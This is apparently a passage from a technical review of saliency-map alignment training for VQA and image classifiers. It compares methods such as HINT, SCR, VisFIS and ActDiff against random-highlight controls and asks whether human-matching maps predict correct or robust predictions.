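Shrestha and colleagues ran the random-highlight control that the earlier studies lacked. They retrained UpDn with HINT and SCR, first using the human scores and then using irrelevant regions, which they made by replacing each human score s with 1 − s. In two more versions, they gave every region a random score between 0 and 1, and either kept the scores fixed or drew new ones on each pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent. Its random condition is the version with new scores on each pass; fixed random scores gave nearly the same test results.

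| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | Yes/no test questions | "Other" test questions | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
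| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random regions | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without regions | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

Training on human-highlighted regions improved overall test accuracy by at most 0.2 points more than training on irrelevant or random regions, and the differences were not statistically significant. The HINT network trained on human regions and the one trained on changing random regions were both right or both wrong on 91.9% of test questions, compared with 83.6% for the human-region network and ordinary UpDn.

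The last row uses a penalty that involves no saliency map. Shrestha and colleagues added a term to the loss that treats every answer as wrong:

total loss = mismatch(scores, correct answers) + λ × mismatch(scores, all zeros)

With λ = 1, the loss for a correct answer is lowest when its score is ½ instead of 1, so the network can no longer fit its training answers closely. The version in the table applied the extra term to a fixed 1% of the training questions.

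Shrestha and colleagues propose that all these methods work by weakening what the network has learned about how often each answer occurs. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in training, and "yes" is more common in the test. As an invented example, suppose "no" is the right answer to 70% of yes/no questions in training and 30% in the test. A network that always answers "no" would get 30% of the test questions right, while random guessing would get about 50%. Weakening the bias toward "no" therefore raises accuracy even if the network makes no better use of the picture. Nearly all of the improvement came from yes/no questions, which fits this account.

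The fall in accuracy on the training questions, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 78.0%, also fits this explanation. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a network that had learned to use the relevant regions would do well on both training and test questions. This argument is weaker than the random-region result, because a network that stops using a shortcut should lose some accuracy wherever the shortcut works. Accuracy also fell on VQA v2, where answer frequencies stay the same between training and test questions. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain there, but they also trained on questions without human attention maps.

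Training with HINT on human regions made the network's maps match human highlights somewhat better. On VQA-CP, the rank correlation between the network's scores and human scores was 0.10 after training on human regions, about 0.05 after training on random regions and 0.01 for ordinary UpDn. However, overall test accuracy was no higher with human regions than with random ones.

Even after training on human regions, few correct answers seemed to be based on the right evidence. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. This was true of 29.8% of correct answers with HINT and 19.8% with SCR. These figures may be too low, because detected regions overlap and a region outside the top three can still show the right object. They also depend on gradient scores faithfully measuring each region's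 influence.

The content of the highlights may have mattered for the "other" questions, where SCR scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with random ones. But the penalty without regions scored 47.8%, so random regions may have lowered the score in a way that human regions did not. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) objects more broadly that researchers had designed almost every published method evaluated on VQA-CP specifically to do well on its test set, and that this defeats the purpose of the benchmark.

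### When the relevant object is missing

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate alignment training because the relevant objects are often missing from the network's input. For example, if the object detector mistakes a cow for a horse, highlighting that region trains the network to answer "cow" from the description of a horse.

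They measured the problem on GQA, a dataset with automatically generated questions and detailed records of the objects in each picture. The detector correctly described all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions. Researchers usually convert highlights into region scores by position alone. This method marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant, compared with only 2.6 when the description also had to match.

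To correct both faults, Reich and Schultz added missing objects to the training data, fixed wrong descriptions, and highlighted only regions that matched in position and content. They left the test data unchanged but separately scored the questions where the detector had correctly described everything relevant. The table shows how many points each method added to accuracy on shifted data, compared with the same network trained on the same features without that method. LXMERT is a transformer for VQA, and attention alignment trains the attention weights to match the highlights.

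| Method | UpDn, usual setup | UpDn, corrected setup | LXMERT, usual setup | LXMERT, corrected setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.4 | +1.6 | −3.2 | −2.2 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Attention alignment | −0.9 | +3.6 | – | – |
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +6.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |

The correction helped attention alignment and VisFIS most. Attention alignment had failed in Selvaraju and colleagues' experiment. VisFIS combines several losses, and its gains in its original experiments disappear with random highlights. HINT and SCR gained little on UpDn and nothing notable on LXMERT. Filling in the missing objects without any alignment loss raised UpDn's accuracy on the fully described questions from 55.9% to 62.5%, a larger gain than any of the four methods then added.

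Reich and Schultz compared precise highlights with ones based on position alone, but not with random ones. With the position-based highlights, the gains on UpDn fell to 3.9 points for VisFIS and 1.5 for attention alignment. This is some evidence that the content of the highlights matters when the input contains the right objects. But position-based highlights still mostly point to the right part of the picture, so the comparison does not measure how much of the gain would remain with random ones.

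GQA's highlights also come from the records used to generate its questions, not from people explaining their answers. When Reich and Schultz repeated the experiment with human attention maps on questions written by people, they found no consistent benefit. In the corrected setup, UpDn scored 28.6% on shifted data without an alignment loss and between 26.6% and 28.9% with one. They note that the correction itself worked less well here because the object records for these pictures cover only 80 kinds of object and the questions often require common sense.

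In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz show that accuracy on shifted data is weak evidence that a network uses the right objects. On the shifted version of GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but it passed a test of whether it relied on the relevant objects for only about a third of those correct answers (14.9% of all questions).

They therefore built a stricter test by editing the network's input. For example, if the answer was "cat", they replaced the description of the cat with that of a dog or a bird and updated the correct answer, but left the question unchanged. UpDn got only 16.3% of the edited questions right. Training on data with the missing objects filled in raised this to 64.4%. With either kind of training, fewer than 4% of answers were correct but did not rely on the relevant objects.

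### Penalising evidence outside the object

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, try to improve alignment training with a more faithful attribution method. The method divides an image into 50 parts and searches for a small set that supports the model's prediction, adding one part at a time. If the most influential part lies mostly outside the region people marked, a loss term penalises its support for the prediction. A second term penalises parts added later that lie outside the marked region if they add too much support. Parts inside the region are not penalised. To limit computation, Chen and colleagues applied these terms only on every tenth training step and only to images the model already classified correctly with high confidence.

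They tested the method on three image classifiers and two datasets that include outlines of the target objects. The numbers are accuracy in percent. "Gradient penalty" is Ross and colleagues' method from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gradient penalty | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 60.8 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 51.5 | 53.7 | 56.9 |
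| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 67.1 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 72.5 |

Most of these gains are on data similar to the training data, where we would not normally expect removing shortcuts to help. The only test on shifted data added random noise to the Saliency-Bench images. With this noise, the new method's lead over ordinary fine-tuning grew from 0.9 to 4.1 points for ResNet-101 but shrank from 4.8 to 1.6 points for CLIP.

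Chen and colleagues also trained an agent that operates a phone by looking at the screen and choosing where to tap. They collected 936 single-step Android tasks and marked the correct button or icon in each. The agent's success rate rose from 84.61% with ordinary fine-tuning to 89.23% with their method. On tasks where its saliency map pointed to the correct item, the rate rose from 96.22% to 100%. These percentages all match whole numbers of successes in a test set of 65 tasks. If the test set was that size, the overall improvement was three more successful taps.

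None of the comparisons replaced the marked regions with random or irrelevant ones. This matters because the penalty makes the model less confident when it is given only certain parts of a picture, and that might improve accuracy whichever parts are chosen. Chen and colleagues also did not test faithfulness after training. They relied on earlier evidence for their attribution method and used the same method to judge the trained classifiers' maps, which highlighted the target object more often than before.

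Their method has an advantage over guiding attention because its scores come from the model's outputs for parts of the picture, so lowering the score of a background patch changes how the model responds to that patch. However, the model could learn to ignore background patches shown alone and still depend on the background in a complete photograph.

### Matching a model's own map

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an image classifier without human highlights. Their premise is that flipping or rotating a photograph should not change which object the classifier relies on. The method searches the original picture for a short sequence of regions that supports the correct label, then transforms the picture and the regions together. The loss requires the classifier to prefer the corresponding regions at each step of the search, and requires those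 regions alone to give the label a probability of at least about 0.7.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings, ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. CGC is an earlier method that makes gradient-based maps consistent.

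| Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.4 | 36.1 | 16.0 | 35.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2 | 36.6 | 19.6 | 29.3 |
| CGC | 82.5 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 35.8 |
| New method | 82.6 | 40.9 | 21.1 | 36.7 |

The improvements over ordinary fine-tuning are much larger on shifted data than on familiar data, and no one had to mark regions to achieve them. But Jiao and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.00005 for their own method and 0.0002 for CGC. A lower rate changes a pretrained model less, which alone could have preserved accuracy on drawings. On two convolutional networks, the new method raised average accuracy on transformed pictures by 0.55 and 0.33 points and slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

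An earlier method of this kind also gave better results in its original study than in Jiao and colleagues' comparison. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes blending pairs of pictures that have the same label but come from different sources, and training the model so that its saliency map for the blended picture matches a blend of the maps for the two originals. This raised accuracy on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera locations from 46.1% to 53.0%. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, it reduced ImageNet accuracy to 78.8%, below its level before fine-tuning.

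Jiao and colleagues did not run a control with random target regions. Their faithfulness scores improved on a smaller version of ImageNet, where the area under the insertion curve rose from 0.45 to 0.68 and the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.14 to 0.05. But they computed these scores with the attribution method used in training, and the loss directly rewards high confidence from a few regions. The scores therefore show that the classifier's response to partial images changed, but they don't establish that it uses the same evidence when it classifies whole images.

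They also checked how well the maps located the labelled object, and found that the improvement carried over only partly to a gradient-based method not used in training. For the smaller of two transformers, the share of pictures in which the map hit the object rose from 82.4% to 89.1% with the map used in training, but barely changed with the gradient-based method (86.6% before and 86.4% after). For the larger transformer, the gradient-based figure rose from 49.1% to 55.9%.

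### What a convincing experiment needs

A random-highlight control should keep everything about the highlights except their connection to the picture. One way is to shuffle the human masks between pictures, which preserves their sizes, shapes and tendency to cover the centre. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes this control for a vision transformer trained on records of where people looked. On all five measures, the model trained on the real records matched human gaze better than the one trained on shuffled records, so the content of the records changed the maps. To test whether it also changes the predictions, researchers need to compare the two models' accuracy, using the best λ for each.

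Researchers should report accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, test more than one kind of shift, and choose λ without looking at the shifted test set. In *Divisive Decisions* (2025), a new way of training two-label classifiers on human annotations did not improve on standard alignment training for familiar data. On shifted data it helped in only one task, detecting synthetic faces, where the chance that the model ranked a random fake face above a random genuine one rose from 0.602 to 0.651. A model also should not be able to score well on a shifted test merely by abandoning its usual answers. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the test, a model that only loses its preference for "no" will do no better than guessing.

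Finally, the experiment needs a saliency map that wasn't used in training, preferably from a different kind of attribution method, like the unguided maps in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. If this second map also matches the human highlights, that is still only indirect evidence that the model relies on the highlighted regions. Researchers can test this more directly by editing the pictures. The model's answer should change when they replace the highlighted cat with a dog, but not when they replace the background. Running the same edits on the model trained with shuffled masks would show whether the human highlights were responsible for the result.

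## Whether a matching map signals a correct prediction

Even if alignment training fails to improve a model, people might still use agreement between saliency maps and human highlights to decide what to trust. Within one model, the maps might match the highlights better for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Among several models, the one with the best-matching maps might be the most reliable on new data. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tested both possibilities. It first introduced a VQA training method whose gains, unlike those of HINT and SCR, disappeared when random regions replaced the human-highlighted ones.

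### Four extra objectives

Their method, VisFIS, adds four objectives to the ordinary task of answering correctly:

- Sufficiency: the network should still answer correctly when it sees only the regions people marked.
- Uncertainty: when it sees only the unmarked regions, it should give every possible answer the same probability.
- Invariance: the saliency map should give the unmarked regions scores of zero.
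- Alignment: the saliency map should have the same proportions as the human scores.

For an input x with the correct answer y, the loss is

total loss = λ₁ L(f(x), y) + λ₂ L(f(marked regions), y) + λ₃ KL(uniform, f(unmarked regions)) + λ₄ mismatch(map, human scores) + λ₅ Σ |map scores of unmarked regions|

L is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. To hide a region, the researchers replace its description with a list of minus ones. Only the last two terms use a saliency map, and that map is the input gradient.

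The mismatch depends on cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists regardless of their scale. For the question about bananas, the human scores were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the network's were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their cosine similarity is 0.60, where 1 means identical proportions. If only the bananas count as marked, the invariance term scales the network's scores to length one and adds up those of the other two regions, which gives 0.91 + 0.37 = 1.28.

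The table shows accuracy on shifted data, in percent. The shift changes how often each answer occurs, as in VQA-CP. The second row is a control that hides random regions during training and uses no highlights.

| Training | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, GQA | UpDn, VQA-HAT | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 | 73.8 |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 | 73.5 |
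| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 | 74.6 |
| VisFIS, human regions | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 | 74.8 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 | 71.8 |

VisFIS did best in every column, but it added only about one point on LXMERT, a much stronger model. On VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets with attention maps from people, it gained about 2.5 points over training on labels alone.

The 10.5-point difference between human and random regions on CLEVR-XAI overstates the value of the highlights, because random regions made the network worse than ordinary training did. An experiment in *VisFIS* shows why. When random regions replaced the human ones in the sufficiency objective alone, accuracy on shifted data fell from 43.8% to 36.7%. With random regions, this objective trains the network to answer from regions that may not contain the answer. Random regions lowered accuracy to 39.6% in the alignment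 objective and to 41.9% in the uncertainty objective, and made no real difference in the invariance objective (44.2%). The 4.7-point lead over the control that hides random regions is a fairer measure of the benefit.

The size of the gain also depends on how the data are split. When Ying and colleagues split CLEVR-XAI at random three more times, VisFIS beat ordinary training by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points, compared with 7.0 in the main experiment.

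### Four million predictions

Ying and colleagues studied when a matching map goes with a correct answer, using 4 million test predictions from UpDn networks trained on CLEVR-XAI in different ways. They measured each map's plausibility as its rank correlation with the human scores, and sorted the maps into three groups by faithfulness, using sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For sufficiency, the most faithful group contained the maps whose top regions alone kept the answer's probability within one percentage point of its original value, which was about half of the maps.

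In the most faithful group, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when its maps were most plausible and about 12.5% of the time when they were least plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. The pattern also appeared on the other two datasets and on LXMERT, though it was weaker in some settings.

Two of their examples show how an unfaithful map misleads. One network correctly answered that a cat's eyes were yellow, although its map matched the human one poorly. Another wrongly identified a food as a hot dog, although its map matched well. Neither map showed what the network had used, so how well it matched the human one didn't indicate whether the answer was correct.

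The 90% and 12.5% figures are the ends of a fitted curve, and few maps are near either end. If those ends are at correlations of 1 and −1, the curve gives an accuracy of about 53% at a correlation of 0 and 68% at 0.3. The average correlation for the different kinds of training was between 0.09 and 0.37, so the difference in accuracy between typical maps is much smaller.

Ying and colleagues caution that the trend may not be causal. A small, half-hidden object could lead to both a scattered map and a wrong answer. The trend fits their view that correct answers come from reasoning as a person does, but part of it may be specific to the task. In CLEVR-XAI, the marked objects usually contain everything needed to answer the question, so a network that actually depends on them has a good chance of being right. Human highlights for a medical scan or a legal text may be less complete.

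To score a map's plausibility, someone has to mark the relevant regions of the new picture, and a person who has done that can usually answer the question without the network. A warning system therefore needs a substitute for the human highlights. It also has to predict errors better than the confidence score the model already provides, and the analysis of the 4 million predictions did not compare plausibility with confidence.

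### Flagging errors at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) made that comparison with chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on images from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the findings flagged were false alarms, so a reliable warning of errors would have been useful.

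Their substitute for human highlights was an automatic outline of the chest. For each map, they calculated

enrichment = (share of the map's total inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If 80% of the map's total is inside a chest that covers half of the image, the enrichment is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the whole image scores 1. The table gives the results for the convolutional network's flags, using Grad-CAM maps. The middle columns show the chance that a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is how far the network's output was from its threshold for flagging the finding. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector, which the researchers had fitted on NIH data.

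| Site | Enrichment | Confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was useful only in Hanoi, where it still did worse than confidence and made the combined detector worse. The detector was trained on NIH data, where, at a given level of confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so the detector adjusted its scores in the wrong direction. For the transformer, enrichment scored between 0.522 and 0.536 at the three sites. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

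The reversal probably comes more from the mix of findings than from the maps. Suppose that most flags for enlarged hearts are right and have concentrated maps, while most flags for scarring are wrong and have diffuse maps. Enrichment will then predict correctness overall, but it won't help identify the heart flags that are wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at each finding separately, the median score for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to guessing. They also point to differences in the labels. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, but a program had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some NIH flags counted as wrong may have been right.

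A hospital would do better to rely on confidence than on enrichment. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share from 64% to 65%.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, and this evidence is usually in the chest too. The chest outline is also a very loose standard because it contained nearly everything radiologists had marked, so a map could score well while highlighting the wrong lung. An earlier study by Zain and colleagues, which Chapagai and colleagues cite, used a stricter standard. It compared maps with radiologists' boxes on the Hanoi data and also concluded that overlap is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.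 Neither result contradicts the finding in *VisFIS* about faithful maps, because Chapagai and colleagues did not sort their maps by faithfulness. They checked only that the maps changed when they randomised the networks' weights.

Written explanations have a similar weakness to saliency maps. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports on models that explain their judgements of images in words. After the models were trained on written reasoning, 74% to 81% of their wrong predictions still came with an explanation that counted as valid, meaning it fitted both the image and the prediction.

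Treating a mismatch as a sign of error would also raise false alarms. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for models that process images and text, describes correct answers whose maps disagreed with human attention. In one case, people looked at the players to answer a question about a sports photograph, while the model relied on the surface and lines of the court.

### Comparing whole models

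Measuring average agreement over a dataset is easier than providing a warning for each prediction, because researchers need human highlights only for a test set. But across the UpDn networks in *VisFIS*, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19. The table shows how each objective affected plausibility and accuracy on CLEVR-XAI.

| Training | Accuracy on shifted data | Average plausibility |
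|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 0.29 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8% | 0.23 |

The alignment objective improved both accuracy and plausibility. The sufficiency objective improved accuracy almost as much but nearly halved plausibility. The most accurate networks had less plausible maps than networks trained only on labels.

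Ying and colleagues attribute this to differences in faithfulness. In the networks with the lowest average plausibility, about half of the poorly matching maps were in the least faithful group. A mismatch in that group didn't indicate a wrong answer, so these networks could be accurate even though their maps matched poorly. In networks with middling plausibility, 85% of the poorly matching maps were in the most faithful group, where a mismatch usually went with a wrong answer. These errors offset the high accuracy on predictions with matching maps.

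Ying and colleagues also tested whether a network is "right for the right reasons" with three measures that don't use saliency maps: its accuracy when it sees only the marked regions, its confidence when it sees only the unmarked ones, and how often its answer stays the same when unmarked regions are added to the marked ones. VisFIS improved all three, raising accuracy on the marked regions alone from 48.8% to 76.7%. This is partly because VisFIS trains networks to answer from those regions alone, and hiding random regions, without using any highlights, already raised accuracy to 73.6%.

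They then asked whether these measures, taken on familiar data, could predict accuracy on shifted data. They fitted a formula to 90 networks, tested it on 10 others, and repeated this with 10,000 random splits.

| Information used for the forecast | Correlation with accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on marked regions alone | 0.333 |
| Ordinary accuracy on familiar data | 0.863 |
| Ordinary accuracy and the three "right reasons" measures | 0.852 |
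| Ordinary accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 |
| Ordinary accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Neither the "right reasons" measures nor plausibility gave a better forecast than ordinary accuracy. Average confidence did, except with LXMERT. Similarly, in Ferreira and colleagues' text classifiers, agreement with human highlights did not identify the training runs that did best on new data. Ying and colleagues still consider the three properties desirable but do not recommend them as forecasts. They studied only one kind of shift, and all the networks received pictures as lists of detected objects, so results may differ in other settings.

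When a shortcut works perfectly on familiar data, a model's accuracy on that data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new data. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) show in *Explanation Alignment* that the average agreement between saliency maps and human explanations can help in such cases. They score each image by either intersection over union or the pointing game, then average the scores over a dataset. The pointing game gives a score of 1 if the map's highest-scoring pixel is inside the human highlight and 0 otherwise.

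One experiment added a coloured square to each MNIST image of a handwritten digit, using a different colour for each digit from 0 to 9. A network trained on these images reached 99.6% accuracy on test images with the same colours, but only 46.1% when the colours were random. A second network, trained with random colours, scored 98.1% on both tests. Anyone who had only the test images with the same colours would have preferred the worse network. But the highest-scoring pixel was on the digit in only 4.8% of the worse network's saliency maps, compared with 69.9% of the other's, and this check doesn't require suspecting the squares beforehand.

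In the second experiment, the researchers trained a network on photographs of faces in which people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair were not. It detected smiles with 93.6% accuracy on similar data and 66.2% on balanced data, and its maps never peaked on the mouth. The maps of another network, trained on balanced data, peaked on the mouth 26.3% of the time.

However, a low score does not prove that a network is biased. Bang and colleagues trained three more networks on the balanced data, and all three reached 92% or 93% accuracy.

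| Network | Map peaks on the mouth | Map peaks on the nose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% |

Someone who checked only the mouth could hardly have told network B from the biased one. Bang and colleagues consider such differences useful, for example when choosing a network that will work when people wear masks. They recommend comparing maps with several reasonable highlights, but someone must first decide which kinds of evidence are acceptable.

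Bang and colleagues also scored 195 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Some accurate models had low agreement with the human highlights, and some models with high agreement were inaccurate. Agreement did not correlate with how well a model's internal features transferred to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with one training example per category. They note that these pictures usually contain a single object, so the test may not require the reasoning that agreement is supposed to measure. The scores also depended on the attribution method. Average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, and transformers scored lower than convolutional networks partly because their gradient maps are blocky. Comparisons are therefore safest between similar models with the same attribution method.

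### Better predictions without better maps

Viviano and colleagues set out to show that correcting a network's saliency maps would make the network generalise better, but they came to doubt it. They started with a task that required counting crosses while ignoring a misleading box in the corner, then used two X-ray tasks that had their own shortcuts.

They compared several ways of using human masks in training. Two penalise gradients outside the mask: Ross and colleagues' original penalty and a variant called GradMask, which uses the difference between the network's two outputs. Their own method, ActDiff, doesn't use a saliency map. It makes a copy x̃ of each image in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, and penalises the network if its internal description h of the two images differs:

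total loss = task loss + λ ‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖

An adversarial method has the same goal. It trains a second network to tell the two descriptions apart and trains the first network to prevent this. As a simple control, the researchers also trained networks only on the shuffled copies.

On the crosses, overlap and accuracy rose together. Networks trained with the masks used the box less than the ordinary network did, and their maps highlighted it less. Training with the two gradient penalties was unstable and never reached the best performance. Networks trained only on shuffled copies were an exception to the link between overlap and accuracy, because they counted the crosses well even though their maps still highlighted the box when it was present.

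The first X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the images with the condition came from the PadChest dataset and 10% from NIH. In testing, 10% came from PadChest and 90% from NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where the two sources differed visibly. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had entered the patient from the front or the back. One of these types made up 90% of the images with pneumonia in training and 10% in testing. The masks were boxes that marked the signs of pneumonia.

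The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC near 0 means the network is systematically wrong. Overlap is the intersection over union between the mask and a gradient map.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
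|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but the highest average AUC came from networks whose maps had not improved. In the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell slightly. Overlap also fell when the maps were computed with integrated gradients or occlusion. GradMask produced the best maps, but its predictions were no better than random guesses, which was still an improvement on the systematically wrong predictions behind the AUC of 0.20. Across all training runs, AUC and overlap were positively correlated with the crosses but not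 in either X-ray task.

When the training data contained no shortcut, better maps brought almost no benefit. GradMask raised overlap in the heart task from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. ActDiff lowered AUC here, from 0.93 to 0.63 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

The results for the crosses and the X-rays most likely differed because the box occupied a separate part of the image. The direction of the X-ray beam changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and abdomen, so a network can use this shortcut even inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove a misleading feature there. They add that a network may learn to detect a pattern inside the mask and then respond to the same pattern elsewhere, which would produce highlights outside the mask even if the network had learned something useful.

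Poor maps could also hide a real link between a network's accuracy and the evidence it uses. If the boxes covered a tenth of each image, randomly chosen pixels would have an average overlap of about 0.05, and many of the pneumonia scores are not far above that. Viviano and colleagues did not test whether their maps were faithful, and the results in *VisFIS* suggest that plausibility should be uninformative when maps are unfaithful. Still, the experiments by Viviano and colleagues show that someone with standard maps could not have picked out the networks that generalised best.

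Viviano and colleagues describe other limits. Their datasets were small, with large shifts, and all were medical except the crosses, so they think the relationship needs testing elsewhere. They also chose each method's settings using validation images with the same reversed shortcut as the test images. A hospital preparing to use a classifier would seldom have such validation images.

In a newer medical example, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier with CGC, the method that makes maps consistent when an image is flipped or cropped. The share of maps that peaked inside the tumour rose from 27.2% to 36.0%, while accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.9%, a difference they do not treat as evidence of improvement. Of the three faithfulness scores, the insertion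 score improved, the deletion score got worse, and the score based on removing whole regions stayed the same.

Pituitary tumours showed the largest mismatch in this study. Both classifiers identified them with over 94% accuracy, but fewer than 13% of the maps peaked on the tumour. Earlier work had shown that the type of tumour in this dataset is predictable from other parts of the image, partly because of how the dataset's creators selected the slices. The maps may therefore correctly show what the classifiers use. If so, the mismatch doesn't signal errors on this dataset, but it could be a good reason to worry about errors on scans from elsewhere. Akter and colleagues used one kind of network and one random seed, and did not test the classifiers on scans from another source.

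### Cleaner maps as a result of robustness

When well-matched maps and reliable predictions occur together, the reliability may have caused the match. Some networks are trained for adversarial robustness, which is resistance to small, deliberate changes to an input that are meant to alter a model's output. Researchers noticed that these networks produce gradient maps in which the object is easier to recognise, although nobody had trained the maps to look that way. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) later studied this effect in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*.

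Etmann and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier that chooses between two labels according to the sign of x · z, where x is the image and z is a list of weights. The smallest change that flips the label has the size

robustness = |x · z| / ‖z‖

The gradient of x · z is z, so z is also the saliency map. The formula for robustness therefore also measures how closely the map points in the direction of the image, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. This means a more robust linear classifier must have a map that looks more like the image. For an image with two pixels, x = (3, 4), the weights (1, 0) give a robustness of 3. The weights (0.6, 0.8), which are proportional to the image, give 5, the highest possible value.

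This "alignment" compares the map with the image itself, not with human highlights. A map that resembled the whole photograph, including the background, could score well. This measure is only indirectly connected to saliency alignment. The outlines people draw follow an object's edges, so a map that shows those edges clearly may overlap better with the outlines.

To test the idea on real networks, they penalised large gradients with Drucker and LeCun's method. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a larger network on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

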